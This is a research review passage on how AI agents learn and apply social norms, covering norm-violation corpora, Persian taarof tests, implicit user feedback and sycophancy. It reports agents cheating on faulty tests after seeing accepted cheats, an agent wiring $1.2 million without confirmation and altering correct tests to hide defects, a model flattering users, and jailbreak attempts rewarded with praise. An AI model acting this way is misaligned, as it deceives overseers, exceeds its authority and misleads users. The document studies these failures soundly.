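Agents can break a written rule after seeing others break it without consequence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

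When a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Some may have taken the cheat as permission, but it also showed them how to pass the test, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, most agents cheated even after a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

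Telling agents to resist their group can also make them reject correct answers, as *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) shows with factual questions. When all their peers gave the same wrong answer, 23 open models abandoned a correct answer to 22.8% of multiple-choice questions on average. Instructions to rely on their own answer made models reject peers who were right as well as peers who were wrong. When a model reasoned through the question first, it had its own reasoning to check its peers' answers against.

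An agent can't check an arbitrary norm in this way, because it can't work out by reasoning alone which door a group prefers. It can check a harmful norm more easily, by considering who would be hurt before it joins in.

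## Detecting broken norms in dialogue across cultures

An agent that learns norms from reprimands learns them only after someone has taken offence. To warn a user before they send a message, it has to recognise a broken norm from the conversation itself. It also has to know which culture's norms apply, since a remark can be friendly in one country and rude in another. Most researchers collect dialogues, label the lines that break a norm, and train or test models on those labels.

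### From a norm category to a repair

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RENOVI*, set out the fullest version of the process, using Chinese norms. It has four tasks:

1. **Detect the violation.** The system names the norm category of each utterance (apology, criticism, greeting, persuasion, request, leave-taking or thanking) and decides whether the utterance keeps or breaks the norm.
2. **Estimate the harm.** A violation has high impact if it is likely to upset the other person, make them withdraw from the conversation or damage the relationship. Otherwise it has low impact.
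3. **Produce a repair.** The system rewrites the line so that it keeps the norm, or tells the speaker what to do instead.
4. **Justify the repair.** The system explains what was wrong and why the new version is better, so that the user can avoid the mistake next time.

The category comes first because each category has its own rule. Under the rule for criticism, for example, a boss can tell a subordinate directly that something is wrong, but a subordinate should be much more indirect with a boss. In one sample sentence, an official tells a minister that there seems to be a typo and asks whether the minister agrees.

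### A bill between classmates

One RENOVI dialogue is about two classmates in a café. The writer had to include the norms for requests and leave-taking. One student suggests eating there, but is short of money and asks, "Can you help me pay for it?" The other agrees, and the first says thank you. The student who is paying then says that a gentleman always repays his debts, adds "Remember to pay me back later", and leaves.

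The last line is both a request and a leave-taking, because it asks for repayment and ends the meeting. A request should preferably include a politeness marker, and a speaker taking leave is expected to apologize or give a reason for going. The line contains no politeness marker, apology or reason, so it breaks the norm.

The harm is harder to judge. A small loan between classmates hardly matters, but the remark about gentlemen suggests that the friend might not pay, which could well offend.

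In the human-written repair, the speaker apologises for leaving early, mentions having other things to do, and ends with "It's my treat." The justification is that friends in China often cover each other's small meals, and that anyone who wants the money back should ask politely.

With this repair, the tone changes, but the speaker also no longer gets the money back. The justification allows a polite request for repayment, which would have been closer to what the speaker wanted. A tool that made the same change without asking would give up money its user wanted back.

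Zhan and colleagues also show repairs from four fine-tuned versions of small Chinese models. In the repair they liked best, the speaker tells the friend not to forget to pay and adds "haha", although the justification given for it was that the original line dwelt too much on money. In another, the speaker asks the friend to pay the bill, which reverses who is treating whom.

ChatGPT did much better in 2023. Annotators judged that its repairs fixed the problem in 87% of cases, compared with 96% for human-written ones. It was much worse at naming the norm category, probably in part because a system writing a repair starts with the faulty line already identified.

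### Where the dialogues come from

Much the same team built a simpler corpus, *SocialDial*, a year earlier (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023). It labels whether lines of dialogue follow or break Chinese norms, but doesn't include repairs.

*NORMSAGE* (Fung et al., 2022) extracts norms from conversations instead of starting with a list. It gives GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, five lines of conversation at a time and asks which norms they reflect. The model then checks whether each proposed norm is correct, and whether the conversation supports it, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. Norms that pass both checks go into a collection of more than 20,000. The second check can also detect violations, since a speaker whose words contradict a norm has broken it.

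For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean. A third of the dialogues show how a speaker who has broken a social norm then puts it right.

The table compares the four corpora. Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. The scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the corpora.

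| Corpus | Source of dialogue | Synthetic share | Agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialDial | Chinese students and ChatGPT | 76% of 6,433 | Kappa 0.54 | F1 of 44.1 for detecting violations, or 45.5 for GPT-3 when told the social setting |
| RENOVI | Trained writers and ChatGPT | 94% of 9,258 | Kappa 0.55 for category, 0.68 for kept or broken, 0.59 for harm | F1 of 69.7 for kept or broken (BERT) |
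| NORMSAGE | TV shows, a documentary, chats, calls and negotiations | None, but GPT-3 wrote the norms | Kappa 0.61 for which culture a norm belongs to | 80% accuracy at telling whether a speaker keeps a norm, breaks it or neither |
| NormGenesis | GPT-4.1 | 100% of 10,800 | Model and human quality ratings correlate at 0.93 (Korean) and 0.95 (Chinese) | Native speakers preferred replies from a model trained on it in 68% (Korean) and 77% (Chinese) of comparisons |

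The detection scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models like BERT and GPT-3, but the findings about training data are still useful. In SocialDial, models trained only on ChatGPT's dialogues reached an F1 of about 10 on human-written ones. Models trained on a smaller number of human-written dialogues reached about 20, and those trained on both kinds reached about 43. The synthetic dialogues differed from the human ones in obvious ways. For example, 88% were formal, compared with 36% of the human ones.

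Information about the setting, such as the speakers' relationship, the place and the topic, helped even more, raising GPT-3's F1 from 20.6 to 45.5. This makes sense because a blunt request can be fine between family members but rude between colleagues.

Researchers still use this kind of labelling to test models. *CLUE* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether one turn of a Mandarin conversation meets or violates the expectations attached to it. The prompt includes an instruction not to mistake disagreement or negative emotion for a violation, which is sensible because people can argue without breaking any norm.

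A bigger weakness is that few of the violations in these corpora offended anyone. The writers for SocialDial and RENOVI had to include a line that kept or broke a given norm, and they labelled their own dialogues. Much of NORMSAGE's English material comes from sitcoms, where characters break norms for comic effect. A detector trained on such material may learn to recognize violations written on purpose and miss the accidental ones that a user would want to know about.

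The same caution applies to NormGenesis's findings about how repairs differ between languages. The most common sequence was explanation, apology and compensation in English, apology, explanation and compensation in Chinese, and empathy, apology and explanation in Korean. Each accounted for only about a third of the repairs in its language. Because GPT-4.1 wrote all the dialogues, the counts show how that model portrays Americans, Chinese people and Koreans when they apologise. They may also reflect meaningful cultural differences, as Hong and colleagues believe.

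### "Be my guest this time"

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver says, "Be my guest this time," but expects the passenger to insist on paying. A passenger who takes this as an offer of a free ride, says thank you and gets out has made a mistake.

This is an example of taarof, a Persian custom of politeness that includes refusing things one wants, making offers one expects others to refuse, and playing down compliments. The taxi driver makes an explicit offer without meaning it, unlike someone who hints at a request.

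In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built TaarofBench, a taarof test with 450 role-play scenarios. They identified 30 kinds of taarof in academic and cultural sources and wrote 100 scenarios, and GPT-4 then wrote two variations of each. That would make 300 scenarios, not 450, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Five native speakers reviewed all the scenarios.

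Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the rest. For example, an employee whose boss offers to pour them coffee should decline at first. But a CEO whose employee has brought in a traditional tea should try it, because a refusal could seem disrespectful.

The model receives the place, the roles, some background and the other person's line, and replies in its own words. GPT-4 then judges whether the reply meets a written expectation, such as "insist on paying". Its judgements matched human judgements on 94% of 50 replies. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people.

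| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. A model with no information about taarof would usually accept the tea anyway, so the high scores in the right-hand column don't show that the models could detect when taarof was inappropriate.

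All five models did best with gifts, perhaps because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse gifts at first, so the models' training data probably included more examples. The models did worst with requests and compliments.

### Polite and still wrong

Most of Llama 3's replies that broke Persian norms were still polite. When a co-worker offered to share their lunch, for example, it thanked them and said it would love to try some, without first declining. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran the model's replies through Polite Guard, a politeness classifier from Intel, which rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation.

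A developer who monitored an assistant with such a classifier would see almost nothing wrong, because the classifier checks for friendly and respectful wording, and an immediate "thank you, I'd love some" is both.

Non-Iranian participants had the reverse problem when they encountered taarof. In one scenario, a guest has declined chocolate several times and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." One participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!", but the expected response is to accept a piece, even without intending to eat it.

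### What Persian prompts and training changed

Translating the scenarios into Persian was the simplest way to improve the scores. DeepSeek V3's accuracy in scenarios where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The gains were 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna.

The larger models must therefore have learned a good deal about taarof that they didn't use in English, probably because the Persian text in their training data shows many people practising taarof, while the English text mostly shows people accepting offers they like. Mentioning Iran in the English prompts had much less effect than writing in Persian. When the researchers removed the mention, the three larger models did about as well as before, though Llama 3 lost 12 points and Dorna lost 4.5. The users who most need help, those asking in English how to behave in Iran,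 are thus the most likely to get bad advice.

The researchers then tried three ways of teaching Llama 3. They put 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains it to prefer the better answer in a pair. The table shows the results on 105 scenarios kept out of the training data.

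| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Preference training | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Where taarof was expected, giving the model a dozen examples helped almost as much as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training helped far more, perhaps because it shows the model a tempting wrong answer as well as the right one. It also didn't make the model practise taarof everywhere, since the score for scenarios where taarof wasn't expected (the right-hand column) rose slightly. But judging by the percentages, that column covers only 27 scenarios, so the model got just two more right.

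The 79.5% is not directly comparable to the native speakers' 81.8%, because they answered a different set of scenarios. GPT-4 also helped write the training answers and then judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4 accepts.

Some of the new replies suggest that the model had learned phrases more than the custom behind them. When a friend offered to buy popcorn at a cinema, the model insisted on paying, saying, "You're a guest in our home." The judge accepted this reply. In another scenario, the trained model still said yes at once to a bowl of strawberries.

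### How newer models do

All the models in the taarof study are from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. There don't seem to be any published TaarofBench scores for 2026 models. The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the 2025 results.

The best recent evidence is about everyday norms in general. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations. They asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. They compared how much the estimates and the real ratings varied between societies, and checked whether the estimates correctly showed which societies were stricter.

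| Model | Estimated variation as a share of real variation | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models greatly underestimated how much societies differ, and were often wrong about which ones were stricter about a given behaviour. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. All four models did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

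When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were close to their own estimates for the United States but not especially close to Americans' actual answers.

Prompting in the local language helped here too, but much less than in the taarof test. Across 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. The difference may come from the tasks. A Persian prompt makes a model more likely to talk as Persian speakers do, which is what TaarofBench scores, but estimating an average rating requires knowledge about a whole society.

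Language also can't distinguish between societies that speak the same language. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced this difference in either English or Arabic.

### Whose judgement sets the label

Every score in this section depends on someone's decision about what the norm is. For RENOVI, the team reviewed 1,012 dialogues and found disagreement about the labels in 28% of them. The chief annotator, who had also designed the annotators' training, settled these cases. For TaarofBench, the expected answers came from the academic and cultural sources, and by that standard almost one in five native speakers' replies was wrong where taarof was expected. Some of these replies may have been slips, but others may have come from Iranians who practise taarof differently from how the sources describe it.

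In one scenario, a boss in Iran suggests that the team go out for sushi, but an employee is allergic to seafood. The trained model agreed and offered to choose a restaurant without seafood. The judge marked this wrong, saying that an employee should avoid direct requests and not mention dietary needs at first. Many Iranians would surely make an exception for an allergy, and an assistant that advised against mentioning one would be dangerous.

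Using native speakers as annotators doesn't settle such questions. Two native speakers per country rated the cultural sensitivity of test items for *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), and their agreement was only moderate, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries whether someone should follow a local norm or a conflicting personal preference, such as a guest's wish to keep their shoes on in a host's home. Participants agreed with each other least when they judged their own country. This may be because people know the exceptions to their own culture's norms, while outsiders share a simpler picture of that culture.

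One response is to publish the annotators' disagreement. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models know which norms are specific to a culture and which are universal, includes all three annotators' votes on each of its 3,323 norms, along with labels that reflect split votes. This lets users see which norms are contested, but only 85 norms have a split vote. That number probably understates real disagreement, because the annotators were reacting to labels already assigned and the researchers dropped every norm whose label the majority rejected.

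Another approach is to test whether a model's uncertainty reflects how divided people are. Borah and colleagues found that models could often match the majority's choice, but that their uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.24 at best. For an assistant, reflecting this division matters more than a few points of accuracy, because a user who asks about shoes should be told whether nearly all hosts would mind or only about half.

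Researchers increasingly use language models as judges. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared two such judges with human annotators on whether replies fitted a documented norm. Each model agreed with the annotators about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the model was usually stricter. Hong and colleagues found a similar gap. People rated the Chinese dialogues that end in a repair 4.5 out of 5 for social appropriateness, while GPT-4o rated them 3.5.

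Model judges can also miss plain linguistic facts. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, found that model judges agreed with people about the formality of Korean sentences only 69% of the time on average. A simple check of the verb endings raised agreement to 94%.

### When a country label becomes a stereotype

Labelling norms by country invites stereotypes. NORMSAGE's collection, for example, includes the claim that it is not uncommon for Pakistani couples to first meet on their wedding day, which comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family. To check such norms, Fung and colleagues hid the name of the culture and asked people familiar with both cultures in a pair to guess which one each norm described. They were right 80% of the time. But stereotypes would easily pass this test because people recognise them.

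Fung and colleagues acknowledge that some of the norms may be stereotypes, and that their method doesn't separate, say, Cantonese from Chinese culture. They recommend the system as an aid for experts who review its output. This is reasonable, but checking 20,000 norms is a lot of work, and probably more for some cultures than for others. In *VideoNorms* (2025), annotators changed 18–26% of the details in machine-drafted notes on norms in American TV shows, but 42–53% in notes on Chinese shows.

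Models also stereotype when they apply norms. In one taarof scenario, a woman offers to share her lunch with a co-worker. GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders", although the norm has nothing to do with gender. An answer like this can count as correct because the test checks only whether the reply meets the expectation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored about 13 points higher when the other person was a woman, and some of that difference may come from such reasoning.

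Borah and colleagues found that the models they tested more often let a personal preference override a norm in Western and Latin American countries than in most of Asia and the Middle East. The researchers warn against treating this as a fact about those countries, since it may come from stereotypes in the training data.

Models stereotype people from different countries and also make the countries look too similar. Both can happen when a model has learned little about a society. It gives an answer close to its usual one when asked for a rating, but when asked to play a character, it uses whatever it associates with the country's name.

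Better data on each country would reduce both errors, but an average still doesn't describe the person in the conversation. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest letting users choose how far an assistant adapts to a culture, instead of having it guess from their apparent background. This would help an Iranian user who dislikes taarof, but not the taxi driver, who can't change the assistant's settings.

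*PragAlign* (2026), a study of writing assistance for Chinese and Japanese messages, identifies facts that cultural knowledge cannot supply, such as whether a deadline is flexible or whether the recipient already knows the news. Its system labels each relevant fact as observed, inferred or unknown before drafting a reply. An agent could treat a cultural norm the same way, as an inference about a particular person that it may revise after their next message.

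## Learning from users' complaints, corrections and rephrasings

A user's next message often shows whether the agent's last reply was what they wanted. Someone who responds to a draft with "SHORTER" reveals a length requirement they hadn't stated. This evidence is implicit feedback because it comes from what the user says next rather than from a rating. An agent can use it to correct its replies in the current conversation, as some models did after sanctions in group chats. Developers would also like to use it to improve replies to later requests, but this is harder because they have to work out how far one person's complaint applies.

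### Kinds of implicit feedback

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for four, and the agent suggests a curry with fish sauce. The user might reply in any of these ways:

- **Rephrasing:** "I want a dinner without meat or fish."
- **Pointing out an error:** "That isn't vegetarian."
- **Pointing out an error and correcting it:** "Fish sauce isn't vegetarian. Use soy sauce."
- **Asking for what was missing:** "How long does it take to cook?"
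- **Praise:** "Perfect, thanks!"

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses these five categories, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed a year earlier. Every category except praise counts as negative feedback.

Users often imply a complaint without stating it. One of Liu and colleagues' examples, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", is a conventional indirect request that also implies the first plot was inadequate. The question about cooking time is harder to classify, because the user could be complaining that the recipe was incomplete or may just have moved on to their next question.

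### How common it is, and how hard to detect

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In WildChat, people use ChatGPT for everyday tasks, while in LMSYS they are mostly trying out and comparing models. The second user message already contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 from LMSYS (they dropped one with a faulty label). Feedback was even more common in later messages, and very little of it was praise. Users who get what they want can simply leave, so these counts don't show that most replies are bad.

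The overall share of messages with feedback is uncertain, because the paper's tables imply figures for these conversations that range from about a quarter to more than 80%. Automatic detection worked badly. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, even with worked examples in its prompt, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. The people who labelled the conversations agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.70), so the messages weren't too ambiguous to label. On an easier set of three-message excerpts, the model found 69.2% of the messages with feedback.

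These labels come from outside readers, who can't be sure how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such a reply. This share is much lower than most of Liu and colleagues' figures, probably in part because people can ask for a missing detail without being dissatisfied.

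Saito and colleagues then tested whether programs could pick out those messages. Their score is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the detector, so guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message. Its score fell to about 20% when it was also given the reply that the user was reacting to, apparently because it sometimes misclassified a change of topic as displeasure. A small version of BERT trained on part of the data scored highest, at 33%.

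Some messages are recognisable as complaints only when read with the user's previous message. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". That user had marked the reply as dissatisfying, although asking for more can look like a sign of satisfaction. In the Japanese data, one user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but reported no dissatisfaction.

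Better models will probably raise these scores, but only up to a point, because a user who dislikes a reply may just ask about something else and leave no sign of dissatisfaction in the text.

### Rescoring a reply after the user's next message

A developer can skip the detection step by letting the model work out what the user's next message implies about its reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models this way in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A model can often fix a reply once it has seen the user's objection, so they try to teach it to give the better reply before anyone objects.

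A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the conversation so far, $x$, with a reply $y$.
2. The user sends a next message, $o$.
3. The program inserts $o$ into the original prompt, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer. The same model then rescores the reply it has already written, without writing a new one.
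4. For each token $y_i$, the program compares the new probability with the old one:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

5. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely, given the original prompt alone.

Here $p_i$ is the old probability of the token, which depends on $x$ and the part of the reply before it, and $q_i$ is the new probability, which also depends on $o$. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

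| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |

After reading the complaint, the model gives "YES" a slightly higher probability, and most of the drop in probability falls on the comma that follows it. The last words of the reply still get a high probability, because some explanation has to follow the comma. A rating of the whole reply would have penalised "YES" along with the rest.

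Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate a stronger one. Here, the stronger one is the same model with the user's next message added to its input. They prove that the token-by-token update is, on average, the same as training the model to match that version.

If the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, the probabilities should hardly change, so the model should learn almost nothing from it. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then writes "What is 27*4?", and every $A_i$ is close to zero. The evidence for this is 24 illustrative exchanges, half of which have an unrelated follow-up message. The method also depends on the model understanding hints. A model that reads "Isnt there other way to delete it" as a plain question will find little wrong with its previous answer.

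### Gains and losses by model

The training data were 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected because users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies in these conversations, so each model being trained rescored another model's words.

The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model judge picks the model's replies over a reference model's, with a correction for length. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check. The hard prompts come from Arena-Hard and are mostly maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

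| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse at hard prompts. The changes in the two Olmo models were mostly too small to mean much. The gains can't come from copying GPT's replies, because when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies directly, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

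Selecting the conversations helped. When trained on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4. All four models are small, and none of these tests measures whether users of the trained model would have fewer reasons to complain.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. Another model played a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers and commented on each reply. After 50 exchanges, a model judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B soon adapted to the change. These simulated users were unusually helpful, though, because their instructions were to comment only on the preference. Real users are much harder to interpret, judging by Saito and colleagues'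 results.

### Keeping only the replies that annoyed people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, use dissatisfaction in a simpler way. In the data they started from, GPT-4 had labelled 12% of conversations as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. DRIFT therefore uses the disliked replies as bad examples and has the model write its own good ones. In each round, the current model sees the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to do better, and it writes a new reply. Training then applies Direct Preference Optimization, the method that did best at teaching taarof, to the new reply $y^+$ and the disliked one $y^-$:

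$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$ rises in the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, compared with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{ref}$. $\beta$ scales the difference between the two models, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. DRIFT penalises the whole disliked reply, whereas self-distillation can keep "YES" and reject only the comma.

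After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's score had risen from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, and from 37.7% to 46.6% on AlpacaEval. Corrected for length, the AlpacaEval gain was 3 points (39.7% to 42.7%). Most of that gain came from a warm-up, which alone raised the score to 42.1%. The warm-up used 491 cases in which a user was dissatisfied with a reply and then satisfied with a revised one.

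It is also unclear how much the users' dissatisfaction contributed to the gains. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint from the model while it wrote the new reply, the WildBench score was still 51.0. They also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the replies and no user complained. The 7B model's WildBench score rose about half as much as it had with user dissatisfaction (to 50.3), but the 14B model scored slightly higher than it had before (59.3 against 58.3). Much of the benefit may come from teaching a newer model to prefer its own replies to worse ones, whatever made them worse.

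### When the complaint doesn't help

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether it helps to know what the user complained about. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to old prompts, and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw only the prompt. In another, it also saw the original reply and the complaint. These are the results with prompts from WildChat:

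| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to prompts that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on replies rewritten to meet the user's complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but the worst scores of any training data on WildBench, where the requests are longer and more exact. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before the training. With prompts from LMSYS, the rewritten replies again gave the worst WildBench scores, and they raised MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna.

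Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to supply what users leave unsaid may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely. This fits another of their results, from comparing the rewritten replies with ones written from the prompt alone. They used a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would probably like them. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint, it scored the rewritten reply higher only 19% of the time for LMSYS and 9% for WildChat. Even with the complaint, the figures were 48% and 44%. A reply shaped by one user's objection looks odd to anyone who doesn't share it, but the model is trained to produce that reply as the right answer to the original prompt.

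A cruder method just encourages replies that users praised and discourages those they complained about. It also had mixed results, lowering Vicuna's WildBench score with both sets of prompts but improving Mistral's scores on most of the tests.

### Praise and flattery

Praise is rarer than complaint and less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read some of the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with a request it should have refused. Some LMSYS users were trying to get around a model's safety training, and encouraged it whenever it gave in. Training on that praise would teach the model that giving in was right. (Refusals, on the other hand, explained little of the negative feedback, since fewer than 3% of replies were refusals.)

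Ordinary users can also make a model worse if they like being agreed with. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

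OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A later, fuller account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds a fifth of the user rating to the main score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.90 to 0.78. If it adds the full rating, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. Changing the weight on user ratings can therefore make training reward flattery without anyone intending it.

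Training on users' next messages, a form of implicit feedback, carries the same risk as training on explicit thumbs ratings. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, self-distillation trains a model to maximise whatever the user finds rewarding. This is a reason to think the method aligns models with their users, as they argue, but it also means a model may learn to flatter users who find flattery rewarding. Complaints can also mislead a model. If a user answers a correct but unwelcome fact with "No, that's wrong", and the model believes the user when it rescores its reply, training will make the model less likely to state that fact next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

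### Carrying a lesson too far

Agents can also learn from users without retraining, by writing notes to themselves and reading them in later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even when every request is reasonable.

In one example, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user says, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then writes a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)". In a later session, the user asks it to apply the settings for a month's supplier payments, which would send about $1.2 million to an unfamiliar outside account. The agent asked about the account in all ten runs without the note, but sent the money in all ten runs with it.

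The user had given permission for one deletion, and the note turned it into a general rule. Liang and colleagues had a model judge compare 599 such notes with the original instructions, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader. They distinguish this from a reading error, in which an agent applies a correctly limited memory to a situation outside its limits. To separate the two, they gave some agents the transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. A transcript contains the user's own words, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

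The table shows two of their experiments. In the first, the agent had been told to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and then faced 200 simulated high-stakes tasks, half in everyday life and half in coding. An action counted as unsafe if the agent went ahead without checking with the user. In the second, the agent had spent ten sessions rightly updating outdated software tests. It then met correct tests that were failing because a safeguard was broken. The figures show how often it changed the test so that it no longer revealed the defect.

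| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory / transcript / note | Hidden defects: no memory / transcript / note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% / 33% / 80% | 11% / 45% / 78% |
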